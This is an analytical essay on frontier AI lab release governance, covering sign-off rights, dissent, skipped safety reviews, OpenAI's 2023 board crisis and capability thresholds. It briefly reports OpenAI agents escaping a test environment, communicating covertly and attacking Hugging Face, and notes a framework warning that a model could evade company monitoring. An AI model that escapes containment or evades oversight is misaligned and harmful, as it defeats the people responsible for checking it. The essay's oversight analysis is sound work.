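The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 did not change who holds the decision rights. It refers readers to Appendix B of the older framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment, and OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach when announcing the new one. The new document adds that the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for the purposes of EU law. It gives the advisory group a smaller role, in which the group's recommendations inform the written justification for a release. Not For Private Gain points out that the older framework makes the group responsible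 for judging threat models, thresholds and safeguards, and that the newer one does not. This difference could matter in court, because OpenAI faces penalties under California law if it fails to comply with the newer document. It is unclear whether the reference to Appendix B brings the group's full role under that law.

The greatest power to stop a release comes from a condition of OpenAI's restructuring, not from either framework. In October 2025 OpenAI completed the restructuring, which turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, overseen by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions, one of which lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee require protective measures, up to halting a release. The critics describe this as supposedly an effective right of approval, but note that OpenAI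 has not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security" issues. As of September 2026 OpenAI had not added the condition to its Preparedness Framework, then 17 months old, so an employee who checked it to see who could stop a release would have got an incomplete answer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had started revising the framework by then.

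Outsiders know less about how the advisory group behaves. In April 2025 Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* identified its chair as Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, and quoted a spokesperson who said the company had consolidated "all governance" under the group. OpenAI did not name the other members in the framework. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company "details about safety procedures were very siloed". The framework does not require OpenAI to disclose how often the chief executive rejects the group's advice or decides without it. Either figure would reveal more about the group's influence than its list of duties does.

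### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer sign off on releases jointly. Version 3.4 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, lists approving development and deployment decisions among the officer's duties. An officer who refuses should therefore be able to stop a release, but the policy contains no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

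The officer's independence is hard to judge because Anthropic does not specify in the policy who appoints the officer, for how long, or who can remove them. If the chief executive decides all of this, the second signature may offer little protection when it is most needed. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its implementation, reviews major contracts and receives reports that colleagues have broken it. George would probably have disliked this combination, since an officer who has just approved a release is poorly placed to receive a report that the approval was a mistake. Anthropic has dealt with part of the problem by letting staff report violations to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and by sending any report about the officer's own conduct to a board member.

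The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision when the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with rivals' risks, so four parties can then block it. On paper this is a stronger check than anything in OpenAI's framework. But the officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, and so may be the one who judges whether the comparison played a major role. In that case, one of the two executives whom the extra approval constrains would decide whether it applies.

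Anthropic handled a similar question better elsewhere in the policy by letting several parties trigger a check, which makes it harder to avoid. The company must obtain an outside review if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust finds that redactions in a report on highly capable models leave readers unable to assess its conclusions.

The Trust gained some influence in April 2026. According to Anthropic's record of policy changes, it can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. None of this lets it stop an ordinary release, though a critical review would give it findings it could present to the board.

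Anthropic also clarified that month that it may now use internal feedback to improve the report itself. Reviewers who find a mistake presumably want it corrected, but an objection could get lost in the revision. If a reviewer writes that a safeguard is too weak and the drafters add a paragraph acknowledging weaknesses, the problem looks resolved. It helps that the feedback also accompanies the report. At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff see a lightly redacted version, so a reviewer's colleagues might spot an omission.

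The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts these "veto points" among the commitments that matter most. But he concludes that the policy depends on trusting Anthropic, because its standards are flexible and Anthropic can change them at any time. The board must approve changes after consulting the Trust, which offers some protection against a hurried amendment. The signatories do not have to find that the risk is low. GovAI observes that Anthropic can use a Risk Report to signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high and still proceed. Anthropic does not commit to publishing the reviewers' feedback or any disagreement between the signatories, so the public might never learn that an officer had refused.

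### Google and other labs

Google requires approval but does not name the approver. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, a model that has reached a capability threshold can be released only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. For thresholds concerning AI research and misalignment, internal uses that Google considers high-risk need the same approval. At the more serious thresholds, the approver also receives a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough.

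This is a good default, because the model isn't released until somebody approves it. Google gives few details about who that person or group is. The framework's governance section is one paragraph long and mentions clearly defined responsibilities, reviews by legal, compliance and safety staff, and "escalation procedures". A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and criticises Google's continued reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

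An evaluator at Google who thinks the tests missed a dangerous ability would also have to win that argument during the assessment. Under the framework, a model's risk counts as acceptable if the tests indicate that it has reached no threshold, so the approver may have nothing to decide afterwards.

Google identifies some of the bodies elsewhere, in a 2026 update on its work on AI responsibility (Google, 2026). A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. An Artificial General Intelligence Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, complements the launch forums. The council could be a useful place to take an objection, since some of its members outrank the people running the launch. But the framework's governance section mentions neither body, so an employee could not learn from it whether the council hears objections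 to particular releases.

Microsoft, Meta and xAI published their frameworks in 2025. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates approve or reject a written recommendation to deploy. At Meta, a leadership team approves the release or asks for more testing or stronger safeguards. xAI's framework relies on "risk owners", staff who are each responsible for a class of risk.

The table compares the written rules of the three labs with the most developed frameworks.

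| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the advisers? | The chief executive or a delegate | Not specified for the officer or the internal reviewers | Not specified |
| Who sees the recommendation? | The chief executive or delegate; the board's safety committee can require reports; staff can request a summary | The chief executive and the officer see the report and feedback before deciding, the board and the Trust afterwards | The "appropriate governance function" sees the risk assessment |
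| Must the lab record dissent? | It documents the group's decision and reasoning, with no stated duty to record a minority view | Internal feedback accompanies the report, with no stated duty to keep a reviewer's own words | Not specified |
| Does the decider owe reasons? | To the public, for major releases; not to a dissenter | To the public, in the Risk Report; not to a dissenter | A safety case at the more serious thresholds; no stated duty to a dissenter |
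| Who can reverse the decision? | The board | No stated power of reversal; the board and the Trust must approve some decisions in advance | Not specified |

A lab with an entry of "not specified" in the table may still have a practice. Google may have a well-run forum that records every disagreement, and OpenAI's chief executive may answer each adviser at length. But employees who do not know about a practice cannot invoke it, and a new chief executive can end it without changing a rule.

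### Measured against George's three duties

George wanted the leader to make sure that each serious option has an advocate, even out the advocates' resources, and correct faults in the process before choosing. All three labs' written policies fall short on the first duty. OpenAI wants "a diversity of perspectives" in its advisory group, Anthropic asks reviewers to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Google has its staff write a safety case. At each lab, people examine a proposal to release a model, but nobody has the job of arguing for withholding it. Such a review may be enough to catch a faulty test. It is less likely to produce a detailed plan for a three-month delay, although OpenAI's group can suggest other conditions for a release.

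The labs do a little more about resources. OpenAI's advisers can ask for tests and outside opinions, but leadership controls the funding. Anthropic makes its officer responsible for ensuring that the policy has enough resources. Google involves internal and external experts "as needed". None of the three labs promises in its framework to give an evaluator computing power or colleagues' time to follow up a suspicion, though the team that wants to launch the model will usually have plenty of both.

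Anthropic does best on the third duty. It regularly reviews how it implements its policy and commissions an outside check of its procedures about once a year. Google reassesses its adherence at least annually, and OpenAI's advisory group oversees how the framework works. But George wanted someone to correct the process before the leader made a decision. An annual review might show that the advisers had two days to read the evidence, but by then the model could have been public for months.

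None of the labs has an honest broker in George's sense. The chair of OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer come closest, but both have a stake in the result because the chair decides what the group recommends and the officer signs the decision.

### Does dissent need its own staff?

George Ball had access to Johnson but no staff to match the Pentagon's. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to evaluate catastrophic risks. The team could have given the company's advisers the staff support Ball lacked, but its leadership has changed repeatedly. OpenAI removed the first head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024. The next, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in the spring of 2025 to work on healthcare, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to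 run Preparedness, and he kept the role for about five months.

On 17 August 2026, Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in late July. OpenAI denied this the next day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on self-improving AI, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The remaining dispute is largely about whether people spread across other teams still make up a team.

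There are good reasons to spread safety work across engineering teams. The Next Web notes that a central risk office can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, while the engineers closest to the model take no part in the assessments. Many security organisations have moved their specialists into engineering teams and considered it an improvement. An expert who works with the engineers every day can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix, and colleagues may take it more seriously from someone who understands their code. Specialists spread across teams are also harder to silence, because a chief executive can reassign the head of one team more easily than a dozen people in different places.

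One reason to have a dedicated staff is that an evaluator who suspects that a test understates a model's abilities needs days or weeks to show it, and a manager with a launch date may not want to allow that much time. Someone in a product team who objects is also holding up their own manager's work. OpenAI's arrangement may avoid this if the head of safety controls the specialists' assignments and promotions in practice, but a formal reporting line doesn't guarantee that control.

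Some risks also span more than one subject. OpenAI warns in its Preparedness Framework that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy could evade the company's monitoring and so compromise its ability to track every other risk. The cybersecurity lead and the person studying autonomy might each see only half of that danger. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to put the halves together, but its members are company leaders who presumably have other jobs, and they depend on what the specialists send them.

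Events in 2026 do not settle the argument, because too little is public to judge what OpenAI's Preparedness team was worth. That summer OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team had noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents were communicating, but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The Preparedness team still existed at the time, but the failure happened anyway. In August, after the team's reported break-up, OpenAI still slowed the development of Astra because of its hacking ability. OpenAI has not said who made that decision, and nothing public shows whether the Preparedness team knew about the warning signs in May and June.

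Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the Preparedness team was responsible for combining the evidence on all the risks and reporting it monthly to the board and the chief executive together. It could also call for urgent review of a new danger. OpenAI dropped the monthly report in April 2025, about fifteen months before the reported break-up. That change probably matters more than the reorganisation for whether bad news reaches the board, because even a large and capable team can have little effect if the board receives its findings only through the executive who wants to release the model.

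Testing and objecting may therefore need different arrangements. Specialists can test a model from inside the engineering teams, as long as someone outside the launch decides their promotions. But people are likely to neglect the job of assembling the results and taking an unwelcome conclusion to the board if it is a small part of everyone's work. Five or six people attached to the Safety Advisory Group, with their own computing budget and the right to write to the board, could do that job while the specialists stay in their teams. The board would have to appoint them, because a chief executive would have the same reasons to pick agreeable people for this staff as to pick agreeable people to hold a veto.

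## Making sure the review happens and the board knows

Reviewers can only examine the models they are sent, so a lab can have a well-funded review staff, good tests, independent advisers and clear rules about who signs off, and still release a model without using any of them. A product team may decide that a new version is too similar to the last one to need a review, or try the model on users in one country and call it an experiment. A partner company may release the model on its own schedule. In these cases the safety reviewers have not yet seen the model, so there is no objection to overrule.

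A skipped review is harder to notice than an override, because an adviser who never hears of a release can't complain about it as an overruled adviser can. The best-documented examples come from OpenAI in 2022 and 2023, and they were among the grievances that led its board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft supplied OpenAI with computing power and used its models in products such as the Bing search engine, so either company could release a new model to the public. Their joint safeguard was the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The companies established the board's processes in 2021, before any law required them, and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold was to go to the board before its "first release or downstream deployment". Staff documented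 how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, and Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

This arrangement was sensible, especially because it covered the partner's products as well as the developer's. Its weakness was that a model needed a review only if it had reached a capability threshold. Somebody therefore had to estimate the model's abilities before the review that was partly meant to discover them. Outsiders could not judge how well this worked. In August 2024, two members of Congress were still asking Altman what the threshold was and how the board made decisions (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

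### The test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new Bing chatbot on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, described the episode to the New York Times. Some OpenAI employees believed that the chatbot contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and it did nothing to stop a wider launch.

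This account was partly second-hand, and Microsoft disputed it. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. According to Warren and Trahan, Microsoft later admitted that an early version of GPT-4 had been in use in India before the safety approval.

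OpenAI may have been less at fault than Microsoft. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, citing an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. If so, the reviewers' agreement with Microsoft did not help them much, because Microsoft already had the model and could switch it on.

Starting with a small test exposes fewer people to a faulty product, and Microsoft listed gradual release among its safety measures for Bing. But the test is useful to reviewers only if they hear the results. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that users in India had documented problems in November 2022. After a much larger launch early the next year, the chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, and Microsoft limited them to five turns. The complaints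 from India could have prompted that limit before the launch.

### What the directors were told

OpenAI's directors, who sat above the company's executives and its safety board, also had trouble finding out what had happened. Madhyamam reports that one of them, Tasha McCauley, learned of the Indian test informally, after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

Another director, Helen Toner, says that Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. She asked for the documents, which the directors could have received routinely, and found that the safety board had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, another summary of the New Yorker investigation, gives no count but says that the most controversial features lacked approval.

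The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 also surprised the board. Toner later testified that the directors learned of it on social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media* (2026). Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. She was hardly a neutral witness, since she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that she now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But she and Toner broadly agree on this point.

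The clearest evidence of an attempted exemption comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The court in Musk's case played her recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". According to a summary by AI Directory, she had checked with Jason Kwon, the executive whose view Altman was supposedly relaying, and Kwon's account differed. She then made sure the model went through the review anyway.

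Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review, the Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom. Murati's account contradicts this. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had complained to the directors about the same episode, but conceded in a deposition that he did not know whether the model had been through the safety board. The testimony therefore supports the claim that the model was falsely described as exempt from review, which Murati caught, but not that it was released without one.

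Altman and OpenAI answered mostly by attacking Musk's motives. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly Musk's attempt to weaken a competitor to his own AI company, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports. Musk's motives are a good reason to treat his lawyers' version with caution, but they don't change what Altman told Murati in 2023. When Kokotajlo and others criticised the company in 2024, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and that employees could raise concerns through an anonymous hotline.

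Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers or misrepresented them. A company should be able to determine whether a model needs a review without first having to work out which of these happened. In this case the exemption depended on one executive's report of a conversation, and it failed because another executive checked.

### The dismissal of November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 the directors had several reasons to doubt what Altman told them. OpenAI's nonprofit board formally controlled the business and could dismiss him as chief executive. McCauley testified that this structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. She said that she and her colleagues "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

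Much of their evidence came from two executives. Sutskever, who was also a director, compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most, perhaps all, of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had sent the memo as a disappearing email to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. He had kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

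Sutskever had not verified much of the memo. He believed what Murati told him and did not ask Kwon about the supposed exemption. The memo listed other people the directors might interview, but he did not know whether anyone had followed up. He testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

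On 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Sutskever had expected the employees not to feel strongly either way, but they threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that the company's destruction could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. That may be a defensible reading of a charity's purpose, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs depended on the company. Many also had a lot of money at stake. Kokotajlo's vested shares, for example, were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

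The directors could not even rely on the people who shared their concerns. Murati, who had supplied the screenshots, wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the board for a fuller justification. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at the company, signed the letter calling for Altman's return. According to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms, she said she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

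Within days the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo kept his seat, according to Fortune (2024). Toner gave her first extensive public explanation in May 2024, about six months after the reinstatement and too late to affect it.

A law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to investigate the dismissal concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. But some of the complaints that had damaged that trust were about whether models had passed a safety review, and directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot believe reports about those reviews.

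Reinstating Altman may also have been the right decision, so the reversal shows that the board was weak but not that it was right to fire him. The directors had relied heavily on untested evidence, and hundreds of people who knew the company well thought the board had made a terrible mistake. Even someone who agreed with the directors might have considered Altman's return less dangerous than the whole research staff moving to Microsoft.

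The weaknesses in the OpenAI board's process made one another worse. Because the directors could not trust the chief executive's reports, they gathered evidence secretly. This stopped them from checking it with many people and probably made it harder to publish examples without exposing their sources. They then asked employees to accept an enormous decision almost entirely on trust. They had not prepared Microsoft or the senior staff, whose cooperation they needed, so these people heard the board's case when everyone else did, if at all. George listed allies among an advocate's resources, and the directors needed allies as much after the vote as before it.

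Dismissing Altman was also an extreme response to some of the problems they had found. A director who discovers that two features lack approval needs a way to hold those features back until someone reviews them. Delaying the features would be easier to explain than dismissing the CEO and would frighten employees much less, and the directors could reverse the delay in a week if they were wrong.

### The Safety and Security Committee

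OpenAI has since given a power of this kind to its Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors formed in 2024. Altman was a member at first but stepped down later that year, which made the committee more independent of the executives it was supposed to oversee.

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's power to halt a release a condition of OpenAI's restructuring. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes the other terms. Decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may attend all of the company board's meetings as an observer and see the information it receives about safety decisions. Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed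 powers the committee already had, but OpenAI can no longer remove those powers as easily as it could change an internal policy.

In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, founded a nonprofit that also works on alignment, and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He should be better able than most directors to tell when a test result is weak or a report leaves something out. Like Kolter, he observes the company's board without a vote. He has kept his government post, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

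These arrangements correct some of the weaknesses of 2023. The committee can act on a single model without putting the whole company at risk, and it can explain a delay by naming the missing protections. The two attorneys general might also support the committee, since they would want to know why if OpenAI ignored it. But the committee may not learn everything it needs to, because an observer at a board meeting hears what executives choose to tell the board. OpenAI's former directors attended their own meetings without hearing about the test in India.

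Little is publicly known about what the committee has done. When O'Brien asked in November 2025 whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. He later testified that it had twice formally requested a delay, so it does more than approve whatever it receives. But the public record doesn't identify the models, how long OpenAI waited or what it fixed, and it doesn't show the committee stopping a release outright. The committee may not have needed to if executives fixed problems once it asked about them, but it may also have missed releases that it should have stopped.

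OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee reviewed each year, how many delays it requested, and how often the company complied. These totals wouldn't reveal anything dangerous, though some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of a model's flaws could help attackers. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee in 2025, particularly if it could hire staff. He also warned that the commitments might turn out to be only words on paper. The totals would help outsiders judge whether that had happened.

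### Putting everything in scope

A lab can prevent most skipped reviews by making review the default for every new or changed model that anyone outside the development team is about to use. The policy would cover a pilot in one country, a partner's product, a new feature that changes what a model can do, and use by the lab's own staff. The reviewers, not the product team, would decide how much review each case needs.

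Most changes would need very little review. Suppose a lab makes 300 such changes a year and a reviewer takes half an hour to screen each one. The screening would take 150 hours, or about a month of one person's time. Perhaps 20 of the changes would then go to a full review. Requiring a full review for all 300 would badly slow the lab's engineers and encourage them to describe new models as minor updates to avoid it.

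The rule works better if people can't easily forget it. The software that makes a model available to users could block the release until someone enters a review number. A partner is harder to control, particularly if it runs the model on its own computers, as Microsoft did. The lab can write the review into the contract, require the partner to report every test on real users, and keep the right to withdraw the model. It should do this before handing over the model, because it has much less leverage afterwards.

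### Writing down exemptions

Some releases will still need an exemption. An engineer who has found a serious security flaw should be able to fix it tonight and have the fix reviewed tomorrow. But exemptions should be in writing, and the person who signs one should not work for the product team or be responsible for the launch date. That also excludes the chief executive, who is responsible for every launch date. If the reason is legal, the lawyer who gives the opinion should sign it, so nobody has to rely on another executive's memory of what the lawyer said.

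One page is enough to record the model, the intended users, the reason for the exemption and the date it expires. The reviewers would receive a copy immediately and have perhaps two days to object, except in an emergency. This is only slightly slower than agreeing on an exemption in conversation, and it protects an honest executive from later being accused of inventing the exemption.

The lab should also count its exemptions. One or two a year probably means that the rule is working, whereas fifty would suggest that the rule covers too much or that managers are evading it. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI to list every product that had bypassed its safety protocols and to say under what circumstances it would allow this. A lab that keeps proper records could answer both questions quickly.

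### Reporting directly to the board

The reviewers also need a way to reach the board without going through the chief executive. For example, they could send the directors a monthly list of everything the lab and its partners had released or tested on users, giving the review date, any unmet conditions, and any exemption for each entry. The reviewers should compile the list from the engineers' deployment logs and the partners' reports rather than from their own files, which would omit any release that had bypassed them.

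Executives have some reason to dislike this. Directors who receive raw safety reports may misread them or try to run the company themselves, and engineers may speak less freely if they expect the board to read what they say. Sending the chief executive the same list on the same day would help, since executives could add their comments and would not feel that colleagues were plotting against them. The directors should still meet the reviewers a few times a year without executives present.

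If a complaint concerns the chief executive personally, the directors should first find out whether it is true. They need their own lawyer, a small budget, and the right to interview employees and request documents. OpenAI's directors in 2023 could have asked Kwon what the legal department had said and checked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. The answers might have strengthened their case or persuaded them to do something less drastic. In both cases they would have had more to tell the staff.

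## Fixing thresholds, evidence and testing time in advance

A director can easily find out whether a model went through its safety review. It is much harder to get a clear answer about whether the model is safe enough, unless the lab decided before testing what result would count against a release.

Suppose an evaluator gives a new model ten hacking tasks and it completes seven. If the lab has no rule, the evaluator has to persuade an executive that seven is a worrying number, that the tasks resemble real attacks, and that the danger justifies postponing a launch that may already have a date. The executive can honestly doubt all of this. If the lab wrote down months earlier that six completed tasks would put the release on hold, the evaluator only has to show that the model completed seven, though the executive may still dispute that. A junior employee will also find it easier to cite a rule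 that the executive approved than to tell the executive to be more careful.

Executives accept such rules more readily in advance, when nobody knows whose launch the rule will stop. But a rule weakens any objection it does not cover. If a model stays below the threshold by completing only five tasks, but does something alarming during the fifth, "it only completed five" can sound like a sufficient answer to the objection.

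### Who has to prove what

Often the lab can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as an example. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either.

The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the rule is "release unless shown dangerous", the dissenter has to produce evidence of danger, usually with less time and computing power than the launch team. If the rule is "hold unless shown safe", the launch team has to produce evidence of safety, and a dissenter only needs to point out what is missing.

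Suppose a lab tests 100 models, ten of which are dangerous, with these invented results:

| What the tests suggest | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous | 4 | 2 |
| Unclear | 5 | 38 |
| Clearly safe | 1 | 50 |

A lab that releases models unless they are shown to be dangerous would release six of the dangerous models and hold two safe ones. A lab that holds models unless they are shown to be safe would release one dangerous model and hold 40 safe ones. The two rules differ only in the 43 unclear cases. At the earlier figure of $300 million for a month's delay, holding all 43 for a month costs $12.9 billion. The delay is worth that much if a month is enough to make the five dangerous models among them safe, and if each would otherwise have had more than about a 1.3% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster.

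*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that other safety-critical industries have used safety cases to put the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers do the same, and says they should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. OpenAI now treats safety cases as a long-term goal, but doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

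A lab that both writes and judges its own safety case may also be easily satisfied. Anthropic acknowledges that developers can differ greatly over what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

OpenAI already uses "hold unless shown safe" in one narrow setting. When its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert about a model, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An engineer on duty therefore doesn't have to prove that the model is misbehaving or persuade the researcher whose work the pause interrupts.

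### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, a High model meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. A Critical model might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

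For its High level, OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline helps a dissenter because nobody can dismiss an objection by arguing that a new model adds little to last year's. If each model were compared only with its predecessor, a series of small steps could add up to a dangerous ability without any one step looking significant.

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI commits to halting further development of a model rated Critical until the company has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

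The Safety Advisory Group makes two judgements, and the burden of proof is different in each. It first judges whether the model has reached a threshold. If the automated scores stay below preset levels, the group may conclude that the model has not, and recommend no further action. An evaluator who distrusts the scores then has to persuade the group to order deeper tests. If the model has reached a threshold, the group judges the safeguards, and can recommend release only if it is confident that they sufficiently minimise the risk. Otherwise it asks for more evidence or stronger protections, though the chief executive can overrule it. A dissenter therefore gains a great deal by persuading the group that the model has reached a threshold, because doubt about the safeguards then counts against release.

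The argument may be hard to win because the scores only inform the group's judgement, and some definitions are loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High threshold for cybersecurity as vague. That threshold depends on the model automating attacks, although a model could greatly help human hackers before it could automate anything. An evaluator with good evidence of such help might be told that the model was below the threshold.

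One of OpenAI's Critical tests for self-improvement is met only when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. A dissenter who relied on this test would have to wait until the acceleration was well under way. OpenAI partly solves this with an alternative test, which a model meets if it is a superhuman research scientist.

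OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the April 2025 version was still in force when Astra received that rating in September 2026. That version's detailed examples of safeguards cover only the High level. Anyone who thought Astra's safeguards were inadequate therefore had no standard for the Critical level in the framework to compare them with.

### When a rival has already released

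OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its required safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI announced this clause in April 2025, and Fortune reported that it drew immediate criticism.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding the same help protects few people and may inconvenience many. But the clause also makes the requirement depend partly on the least careful developer. Suppose OpenAI's rule calls for safeguards rated eight out of ten, and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated three. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to four and still be more protective than the rival, as long as it judged that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

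The clause also changes what a dissenter has to prove. An evaluator who shows that the safeguards fall short of the requirement may be told that the requirement has changed, and then has to argue about another company's product. It helps that OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly. However, the advisory group already considers "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI has not committed to acknowledging that comparison publicly. A rival's release could therefore affect the group's recommendation without OpenAI formally using the clause.

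### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once had the clearest rule of this kind. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, required a matching set of safeguards for each level of capability. According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required a temporary pause in training if scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Someone at Anthropic who thought the safeguards were late could cite that sentence.

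Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches their protections.

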